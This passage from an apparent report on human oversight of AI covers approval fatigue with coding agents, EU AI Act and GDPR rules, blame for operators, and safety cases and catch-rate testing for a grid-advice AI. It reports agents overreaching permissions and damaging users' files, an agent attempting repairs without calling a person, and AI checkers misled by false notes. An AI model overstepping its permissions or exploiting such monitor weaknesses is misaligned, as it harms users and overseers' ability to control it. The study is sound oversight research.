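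The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But other evidence suggests that approval becomes routine. Programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

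Asking people to set rules for an AI agent in advance may prevent less overreach than asking them to approve each action. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own permission rules blocked less of the agent's overreach than people who approved actions one at a time, by 25 percentage points in the initial sample. Even the people who approved actions one at a time allowed 40 percent of the overreaching actions they saw.

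A person who approves actions one at a time can also miss the harm that individually harmless steps cause together. An agent might be allowed to read patient records and to send email, but not to email the records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

People seem to engage more when they have a larger decision to make. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. They may reject many of those plans out of preference rather than concern for safety, but a plan at least gives them something they can judge.

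### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the way agents are now designed erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging a fast stream of actions, plans and explanations, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. They also lose skills, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. If developers then treat hasty approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce work that is easy to approve rather than easy to check.

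In the paper, Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because agents take actions instead of returning results for the user to judge, and are changing faster than people can adapt. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because tired people don't read them closely and explanations can increase misplaced trust. They don't expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary soon, because agents that serve people with conflicting needs will still fail sometimes.

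Their case is strongest on fatigue, where Anthropic's experiment also supports it. The evidence that agents cause a lasting loss of skill is weaker. It relies partly on self-reports and on studies of other tasks, such as essay writing, and a decline within one session doesn't show that people still perform worse the next day.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, practice without AI, audits, fewer and better-chosen approvals, and planted errors that trigger a break or retraining when a reviewer misses them. Several of these measures work even when the reviewer's judgement is poor. The researchers acknowledge that measuring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse.

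### Can a second AI check the first?

Anthropic responded to reviewer fatigue by replacing most prompts with an automated check. The check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when it runs without interruption. It also doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in that test, but the gap is still very large.

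Adding a person to the automated check would have helped little. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been unrelated to the check's.

Different AI models also tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Buying the checking model from another supplier therefore helps less than one might hope, for the same reason that adding a second human reviewer does.

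A checker can also trust false evidence. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models computer code and notes from an analysis tool, and asked them to find security flaws. Some notes falsely claimed that the code contained a necessary safety check. One model detected 75 percent of the flawed functions when given true notes, but 64 percent when given false notes about the same operations. Four of seven models tested later showed drops of 13 to 19 percentage points.

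False alarms did much less harm. When a note wrongly listed a safety check as missing, the models often found the check. This resembles the breast-screening experiment, in which experts missed more cancers when the AI had marked nothing. Liu and Gao tested the models on isolated functions, mostly with reasoning turned off, so stronger set-ups may do better.

Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step and showing the model which notes were false worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, though the gain for a second model was smaller and could be due to chance. A hospital or utility that uses one AI to check another should likewise give the checker the original scan or sensor readings, not just the first AI's report that all is well.

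### The case for removing the person, and against it

The best argument for removing the person is that they may make decisions worse. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, adding a person to an AI that already outperformed them lowered performance on average. Software also doesn't get tired, and it can apply the same rule to every case. But it can also repeat the same mistake wherever it is used, as the recall of nearly 4,000 cars showed.

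Accountability is a weaker reason than it seems for keeping a reviewer who has no time to check anything. Someone still needs the authority to explain a decision, reverse it and stop the system, but that person may be a manager or an appeals officer rather than whoever approves each output.

Dignity can be a reason to involve a person, apart from any gain in accuracy. A mother who loses her food benefits may reasonably want to put her case to someone who can understand it, even if the answer stays the same. That supports giving her a hearing, but it is little reason to have a clerk approve her score without speaking to her.

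Rare events are the hardest problem. The software engineer Boris Tane argues that AI agents should respond first when computer systems fail and call a person only for something new. Hochstein (2026) replies in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that an agent may attempt a repair instead of calling a person, and make things worse. The people taking over would have to understand both the original fault and the failed repairs. A limit on attempts would reduce this risk. Anthropic's tool, for example, returns to manual approval after the automated check blocks three actions in a row.

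The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, whatever its capabilities. The case for full automation is strongest when the machine has a better measured record than people on the same task, can stop safely, and has enough trained staff supporting it to handle a major disruption. Waymo meets the first condition on the streets where it operates, but in December 2025 it did not fully meet the other two. Most systems that make benefits decisions have no comparable record.

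Deskilling is another argument against full automation. An office could have staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answer, which would audit the machine and give staff practice. But if ten people share 200 such cases a month, each gets 20, and nobody has shown whether that is enough to maintain their skills.

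## Does a legal duty of human oversight work, and who is blamed when it fails?

The law may require a person to oversee a machine even where the machine makes better decisions alone. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has one of the most detailed requirements of this kind. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and AI used in policing, asylum cases and decisions about public benefits. It also covers AI that serves as a safety component in power, water and road traffic.

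Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

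Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals and benefits offices. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

This division of duties doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only the provider has an explicit duty to make overseers aware of the bias, while the deployer controls their workload and training. They argue that just adding a warning to the manual would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that deployers should share the duty.

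The duty will also be hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and automation bias is hard to prove. A court would probably rely on experts who review the working conditions and records, such as how long each decision took.

The right answer can be disputed, as in an example from Laux and Ruschemeier. Suppose a provider says its hiring tool is fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 percent of men's. From ten men and ten women, the tool picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is below the threshold, but a reviewer could still reasonably judge the result fair because picking one more woman would have made the rates equal.

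A provider can exempt its system from the duty by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports an assessment that a person has already made. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can affect that person too. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so the duty should still apply to most tools that score benefit claimants.

### Which AI Act duties apply in December 2026?

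Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The table shows the main dates, including changes for December 2026 that AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
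| Original bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Oversight duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in policing, public benefits and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
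| Oversight duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The duty on staff knowledge still applies to providers and deployers, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes. But they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, and under the new text they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

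Some systems may never have to meet Article 14. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a medical AI tool before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. The European Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to replace parts of the Act, possibly including Article 14. Cars and aircraft mostly come under their own safety laws instead.

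The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A grid operator's AI that only improves efficiency doesn't count as one unless its failure would endanger people or property.

### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that include safeguards. The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole, because an organisation could have a clerk approve every output and say that a person had decided.

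The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In almost all cases, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan.

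The Court didn't say how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Even if the bank almost always followed the score, investigators would also need to know what other evidence the reviewer looked at and what happened when that evidence conflicted with the score.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. For example, a benefits office might train its staff about automation bias while they continue to base nearly every decision on the AI system's score.

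### British and American rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". This approach relies more on people to complain after a decision, although few appeal.

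The United States has no general federal right to a human decision. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies, in memo M-25-21, to provide suitable human oversight for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Agencies also had to test these systems, train their operators and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the AI, though senior officials could grant waivers. The memo doesn't bind private hospitals or the state offices that run food and unemployment benefits.

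A separate US law from 2016 exempts some medical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses scans can't qualify. The exemption relies on doctors actually doing this review, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they will.

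### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely. Green's argument runs as follows:

1. Oversight policies assume that people will correct an algorithm's errors and supply judgement that it lacks.
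2. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, and neither training nor explanations solve the problem.
3. The policies therefore give officials and the public a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt systems they should have rejected.
4. When a system does harm, agencies and vendors can blame front-line staff, who had little say over the system.
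5. Before using an algorithm, agencies should therefore have to justify both the system and the human oversight with evidence.

Green's main example of false security is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The court trusted judges to use the score with discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so a score that must never change one is useless.

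Green describes how Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a wrong facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the software also blamed the investigators. But the chief had said the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators deserved criticism, but others had decided to use such an unreliable tool.

Green proposes that an agency publish a written case for using an algorithm. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned however accurate the software was. For other uses, the agency would have to show that the algorithm was trustworthy and suited to the decision. Developers would test how well people work with the algorithm, first on volunteers and then on practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's case, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts,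 does for surveillance technology.

The evidence that people oversee algorithms poorly is strong, despite exceptions such as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County and the intensive care doctors who stopped most extreme doses. Even an unreliable reviewer can reduce harm overall. Green's claim that oversight policies lead agencies to adopt bad systems has less support, because it rests on examples. Nobody has compared similar agencies with and without such policies, and some agencies might have bought the same software without a policy.

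Green's procedure also depends on officials being honest. Public review might have stopped Robodebt, but only if the published justification had been more open about income averaging than the cabinet proposal was.

### Twelve flawed assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares many of Green's doubts. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve common assumptions that can make oversight fail.

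| Assumption | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|
| The system will work only in expected conditions | Road markings may be missing or damaged |
| It will pass unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise them as unusual |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | A recommendation affects which options people consider |
| A supervised decision isn't automated | The supervisor may accept almost everything |
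| Operators have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of overriding |
| People and machines work better together | They can combine each other's weaknesses |
| Operators have the means to override | The controls may be slow or unclear |
| Explanations improve oversight | They can make a wrong answer convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many errors are too subtle to notice |
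| Operators know what to do | Nobody may have told them when to intervene |
| Operators are able to do it | They may be distracted or unprepared |
| Operators intend to prevent harm | Their targets may reward speed |

Some of these assumptions are true under some conditions. Explanations helped people check large mazes, for example, and the EDPS itself recommends that systems explain their decisions.

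The EDPS uses a British police tool to show how a supervised decision can become automated in practice. In 2017 Durham Constabulary introduced HART, a machine-learning system that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers could then decide whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS says officers frequently followed the rating, but it gives no figures for how often they followed it or accepted a wrong one, so the example illustrates the risk without showing how large it is.

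The lack of authority is clearer at Ofqual, England's exams regulator. When the pandemic cancelled exams in 2020, Ofqual used a statistical formula, not AI, to adjust the grades teachers had predicted, based partly on each school's past results. About 40 percent of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the formula was used. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements. Within days of the results, the government went back to the teachers' grades. The same could happen with AI if the experts who see a problem have no power to stop the system.

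### Can an organisation make oversight work?

The EDPS is more hopeful than Green and recommends designing oversight better. Operators need a way to intervene, relevant information, freedom to disagree and the intention to prevent harm. Organisations can also share oversight among several people. For example, a second person can judge a case without knowing the first person's answer, and outside auditors can check whether staff have enough time and how heavily they rely on the machine.

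Johann Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may make mistakes or have the wrong incentives. Organisations would have to justify each system, have several people supervise it and limit how long anyone serves as an overseer. They would also have to publish the results of their oversight tests, and people could challenge decisions in court.

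These replies are largely compatible with Green's position. Green accepts that research could improve oversight, but wants agencies to assume it doesn't work until they have evidence that it does. The main disagreement is therefore about what should happen until then. A strict rule could delay a useful system, but a lenient one could expose people to untested oversight. Shared oversight is also limited because reviewers often miss the same errors.

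Better oversight wouldn't answer every objection. Critics of facial recognition worry about surveillance as well as wrong matches, and an officer who corrects every wrong match doesn't reduce the surveillance.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Air France 447 crash, which both involved ordinary automation.

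The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged the employee behind the wheel, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame because she had been streaming a television show, but she may have received too much, since the NTSB had also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators.

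Courts can also divide responsibility. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash to a Tesla driver who had reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, and one-third to Tesla. The AI Act places its oversight duties on companies and agencies, not individual reviewers, though an employer can still discipline a reviewer for a mistake.

### Not looking, or looking and giving way

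Fair blame depends partly on what the operator knew. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, where a person follows a machine without consulting accessible evidence against it, from strong automation bias, where the person considers that evidence and still follows the machine. The paper associates the weak form with negligence and the strong form with deference, which means treating the machine's judgement as more authoritative than one's own.

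Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the right expertise could realistically use it. If the workload is unreasonable, or a record would take far too long to find, a mistake falls outside both categories.

The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues as support for the strong form. Participants used another player's past choices to judge whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6 percent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 percent when they received advice labelled as coming from an AI that encouraged them to cooperate. The same advice from a human expert made no significant difference.

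One objection is that following a machine can be sensible if it is usually right and you are unsure of your own answer. In response, the paper gives the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy. The officer knows that the AI's data include too few people with such incomes, but still accepts its high-risk rating. This is a convincing case of bias because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the rating. Without such a reason, one wrong decision doesn't show that a person trusted the machine too much.

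### Two minutes per scan

Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist two minutes to read each head CT scan, but a full check takes five. She must read 240 scans in an eight-hour shift, and checking them all fully would take 20 hours. An AI tool reports no bleeding on one scan, she signs the report, and the patient is later found to have had a small bleed.

If the bleed was visible only in an image in the file that the hospital's schedule left her no time to open, she did not show automation bias in either sense. Blaming her alone would make her a moral crumple zone. A record showing that she spent only two minutes on the scan would reflect the schedule rather than how careful she was.

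If she spent 20 seconds on the scan and the bleed was in an image she could easily have opened, the weak form fits better. She is partly to blame, but the hospital may be too, because a radiologist who has to hurry through 200 scans may also hurry through one she has time to check.

The case is hardest if she saw a bright spot, thought it was probably blood and still accepted the tool's answer. Suppose the tool has been right in nine out of ten disagreements like this. She may then be right to believe that there is probably no bleed, but that doesn't justify clearing the patient. If a missed bleed is as bad as ten needless scans, a 10 percent chance of missing one is as bad as one certain needless scan. A second scan has only a 90 percent chance of being needless, so ordering it is slightly better.

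She can act on that doubt only if the hospital gives her a quick way to order another scan or pass the case to a colleague. From August 2028 the AI Act should require hospitals to give overseers the "necessary support", and a two-minute limit could be evidence that a hospital has not done so. The radiologist also has some responsibility to report a schedule she knows is unsafe. If she reported it and her managers kept the limit, they would bear most of the blame for errors she had no time to catch.

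## How can an operator show that the human and the machine together are safe enough?

A hospital that gives its radiologists two minutes per scan can't tell whether that is safe unless it knows how many of the AI's errors they catch in that time. Any organisation that relies on people to catch a machine's mistakes needs this kind of evidence, preferably before the machine goes into service. Engineers in dangerous industries already have ways to gather it, although most of their methods predate modern AI.

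Suppose a utility wants an AI to advise its control room operators which power line to switch off when another line is overloaded. Electricity spreads over every path open to it, so switching off one line pushes its power onto others and can relieve an overloaded line elsewhere. NESO, Britain's grid operator, reports in its project summary *Network Topology Optimisation* that planning this by hand gets harder once a plan needs two or three switching actions. It also found partly developed tools for the job in operation at 13 grid companies in Europe, Asia and the United States. Models trained by trial and error can work well on simulated grids, but *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) points out that operators must also be able to audit the models' advice.

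*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the closest well-documented real tool, which TenneT uses in the Netherlands. It proposes new connections inside nine substations rather than switching lines, and it finds its plans by calculation rather than with a trained model. In early use, fairly simple plans could often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. Despite these differences, the tool is a useful comparison because its operators also judge proposed changes to the grid.

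### Tracing one dangerous action

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every part may work as designed but the parts interact dangerously. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain how to use it on real projects, and Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them.
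2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what information comes back.
3. Ask when each control action would be unsafe.
4. Work out why someone or something might take that unsafe action.

For the utility, the loss is a blackout, and the hazard is a grid in which one more failure would overload a line. In the control structure, sensors feed a computer model of the network, which both the AI and the operator's screens use. The AI advises the operator, who sends the command that opens the switches.

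*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) lists four ways in which a control action, such as the command "switch off line A", can be unsafe.

| Type | How it could happen with line A |
|---|---|
| Given when it shouldn't be | The operator switches off line A when the remaining lines couldn't survive another failure |
| Not given when needed | The operator leaves line A on while an overloaded line elsewhere heats up |
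| Too early or too late | The operator acts before a repaired line is back in service |
| Too long or too short | Line A stays off after evening demand has risen |

The last step is to look for causes. Suppose four identical lines, A, B, C and D, together carry 900 megawatts to a city, and each can carry 500. Line D is out for maintenance, but someone forgot to enter this in the network model. The AI recommends switching off line A.

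| | According to the model | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in service | 4 | 3 |
| Load on each line now | 225 MW | 300 MW |
| After switching off line A | 300 MW | 450 MW |
| After one more line fails | 450 MW | 900 MW on the last line |

The advice looks safe, and nothing goes wrong immediately, because 450 megawatts is still below the limit. But the city is now one failure away from losing its supply. If the operator checks the advice with a contingency analysis, the analysis uses the same model and repeats the mistake. The best clue is that each line is carrying 300 megawatts when the model predicts 225.

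STPA treats the operator as part of the system and examines what could cause them to make errors. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists poor feedback, misunderstanding how the system behaves, and mistakes in procedures or instructions as causes. Here, the screen may not show the measured and predicted loads together, the operator may wrongly believe that the AI checks the maintenance log, and the previous shift's notes may not mention line D.

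The utility can derive a testable requirement from each cause. Software should compare the network model with live switch readings and the maintenance log, and block the advice if they disagree. The screen should show measured loads beside predicted ones. Engineers then repeat the analysis with these changes, because the new check could fail or block a switching operation that the grid needs.

STPA takes a lot of expert labour, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) acknowledges, and it doesn't estimate how often anything will happen. A survey, *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that earlier studies had all analysed systems at the level of whole components. Analysis at that level can show that bad advice from an AI would be dangerous, but not which gap in the training data might cause that advice.

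### Turning the analysis into a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim that the system is safe for a stated use, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

The utility needs a number, because "the system is safe" is too vague to be useful. Suppose the AI gives 200 recommendations a month and one in 200 would leave the city one failure from an overload. That is 12 unsafe recommendations a year. Suppose also that the chance of another line failing before anyone restores line A is 1 in 1,000. If operators accepted every recommendation, an overload would happen this way about once in 80 years. If they caught 60 percent of the unsafe ones, it would happen about once in 200 years, and if they caught 90 percent, about once in 800. A utility that will tolerate one such overload in 500 years therefore needs operators to catch at least five in six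 unsafe recommendations, or about 83 percent.

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building the rest of the argument. AMLAS, from 2021, covers the machine-learning part. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At the data stage, for example, the utility would have to show that the training cases include enough days when lines were out for maintenance.

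SACE, from 2022, covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. Developers define where the system will operate, look for hazardous scenarios, and show that the design deals with them. They must also show what happens in conditions they didn't plan for, such as a storm that takes out several lines. An accurate model could pass AMLAS and still fail SACE if the control room has no safe way to work without it. SACE is meant for systems that act with some autonomy, so a utility whose AI only advises would have to adapt it.

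The weakest claim in such a case is often "the operator will notice". It combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| What has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Something visible differs when the advice is wrong | Replays of known faults, with a list of the signs on screen |
| That sign doesn't depend on the data that misled the AI | A diagram tracing each reading to its sensor |
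| The operator looks at it in time | Eye tracking or click records from realistic shifts |
| The operator understands it | Correct rejections in simulator tests, with reasons |
| The operator is free to act on it | Staffing records, targets and past overrides |
| A safe alternative exists | Timed exercises without the AI |

A training certificate or a paragraph in the manual supports none of these claims by itself.

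### How much credit does the operator deserve?

Before running tests, engineers can estimate how often a person will fail through human reliability analysis, which the nuclear industry did much to develop. One widely used method, HEART, starts with a basic error rate for a type of task and raises it for conditions that make errors likelier:

error probability = basic rate × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *a*]

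Here *m* is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the error rate, and *a* is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies. HEART gives a basic error rate of 9 percent for a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention, and *m* is 11 for a shortage of time. The predicted share of errors that the operator misses is 27 percent if the analyst sets *a* at 0.2, and 54 percent if the analyst sets it at 0.5.

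That is a large change from one judgement, and HEART's numbers come from tasks that didn't involve AI advice. When researchers compared such estimates with how real crews performed in nuclear simulators, the estimates sometimes varied considerably between methods and between analysts. The technique is more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for proving that a catch rate is 83 percent.

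Chemical plants and refineries use a simpler rule. They usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, so the response reduces the risk tenfold at most. The rule comes partly from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in these industries, which limits the risk reduction a plant can claim for an ordinary control system to tenfold. Most alarms run on that system, so the limit applies directly to the equipment and only indirectly to the operator. EEMUA 191, the British alarm guide, allows a plant to claim more if it builds the alarm to safety-system standards and trains operators for that specific event, but it advises against claiming more than a hundredfold reduction.

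Even tenfold credit has conditions. The table compares a high-pressure alarm at a refinery with the AI's advice to switch off line A.

| Condition | Pressure alarm | AI advice about line A |
|---|---|---|
| A clear signal that something is wrong | The alarm sounds | Bad advice looks like good advice |
| Independence from the original fault | A separate sensor | The operator's screens may share the AI's bad data |
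| A defined response | Close a certain valve | Judge the plan, then find another |
| Enough time | Engineers set the alarm early enough | Probably enough the evening before, perhaps not in an emergency |
| Training and regular testing | Established practice in good plants | The utility would have to create it |

Unaided oversight of AI therefore doesn't qualify for tenfold credit, and experiments suggest that it often wouldn't reduce errors tenfold anyway. Overseers who catch a fraction *c* of the machine's errors reduce them by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*), so a tenfold reduction requires catching 90 percent. The intensive care doctors who stopped 83 percent of unsafe recommendations reduced them sixfold, and those recommendations were extreme. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment corrected 45.5 percent of the errors, a less than twofold reduction.

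The utility could earn more credit by adding separate software that alerts the operator when the network model and the switch readings disagree. The alarm would have one defined response, "reject the advice and check the maintenance log". Tenfold credit might then be reasonable, but only for errors that the software detects.

### Testing the catch rate

The direct way to support the claim is to put operators in a simulator, plant unsafe recommendations among good ones and count how many of the unsafe ones they catch. Planted errors can also help keep people alert, but the purpose here is measurement.

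The utility should test operators with faults from its STPA, including subtle ones such as the missing maintenance entry. It should decide beforehand what counts as catching a fault, for example rejecting the advice before sending the command. Operators should handle their usual phone calls and alarms during the test, because people miss more when they have other work. The utility should also score how operators respond to good recommendations, since operators who reject everything would catch every fault.

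Suppose operators catch all *n* planted faults. Their true miss rate may still be above zero. If it is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no misses in 30 trials, the upper bound is about 3/30, or 10 percent. The table gives the exact number of trials needed to show that the miss rate is below a chosen limit.

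| Highest acceptable miss rate | Faults needed if operators miss none | If they miss one | If they miss two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 17 | 27 | 36 |
| One in ten | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| One in a hundred | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The utility needs a miss rate of one in six or lower, so a test of 17 faults could be enough if the team catches them all. But a team that misses 5 percent of faults on average has a 42 percent chance of catching all 17, compared with a 73 percent chance of missing no more than two out of 36. The longer test is therefore fairer to good operators. The utility must choose the length in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding trials until the team passed.

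The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If nine operators each face four faults, an operator who misunderstands maintenance entries may miss several of their four. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the 36 trials provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. Testing more people on more varied faults is better than giving a few people the same fault many times.

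It is easy to test the wrong thing. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied all eight senior operators who used TenneT's tool. None failed any of the 11 steps in a guided exercise, though some needed help, and the three who rated the tool's usability gave it an average of 92 out of 100. This is good evidence that operators can use the tool. But the researchers acknowledge that the test had no case in which the AI gave a poorer solution, so it could not show whether operators would catch the tool's mistakes.

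### Why test results can mislead

People who know they are being tested expect something to go wrong, so they look harder. Tests also contain more faults than real work. The radiologists in the breast X-ray experiment missed two and a half times as many cancers in ordinary work as in a test set where half the cases had cancer. If the operators' miss rate rose by the same factor, a team that just met the utility's limit in a simulator would miss about 42 percent in service. The comparison is rough because reading X-rays is a different task, but it is a reason for the utility to require a better result in the simulator than it needs in service.

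Making planted faults rarer would be more realistic but would take more simulator time. If operators judge four recommendations an hour and one in 50 is a planted fault, 36 faults take 450 hours. At one in ten, they take 90 hours. A utility could run most of the test at the higher rate and the rest at the lower one to see how much the catch rate falls.

Operators can also perform worse in a simulator than they do at work. Some may take less care because a mistake does no harm, and they may not have a colleague they would normally ask for help. Long sessions, familiar equipment and unannounced faults reduce the difference between simulated and real performance but probably don't remove it.

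### From silent trial to full service

The utility can measure the AI's own error rate with a silent trial, in which the AI works on live data but operators don't see its advice. Engineers later check each recommendation against the actual state of the grid. Viebahn and colleagues list a similar check among possible improvements to TenneT's tool, because forecasts are usually flawed. By the 3/*n* rule, the utility would need about 600 recommendations in a row with no unsafe ones, or three months' worth, to show that fewer than one in 200 is unsafe. Three mild months would be weak evidence of how the AI performs in winter storms, though, and a silent trial doesn't test the operators at all.

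The next stage might show the advice to operators in one region, for decisions they make the evening before. TenneT began in much this way, with a tool that covered a small part of the grid. Operators chose from a fixed list of plans, which the company updated about once a month after reviewing new ones with them. New plans every day would have taken too long to calculate and could have overloaded the operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. A familiar list may also make a strange recommendation easier to spot.

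*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes TenneT staff, argues that the tool should get more autonomy only after the current version has proved reliable. It also says that the tool still needs measures of its uncertainty and reliability, and that a comprehensive risk assessment is a fundamental first step. The tool was already in the control room when the team wrote this. Its limited scope and the operators' control over every action reduce the danger, but a strict safety case would have required the risk assessment before the launch.

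Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, moved faster with a different tool, which chooses the reserve power needed to keep supply and demand in balance. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid changed the tool from advising staff to acting automatically. The speed doesn't prove that the testing was inadequate, but one of the project's stated aims was to maximize the tool's usage rate, which measures adoption rather than safety.

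### Watching the system in service

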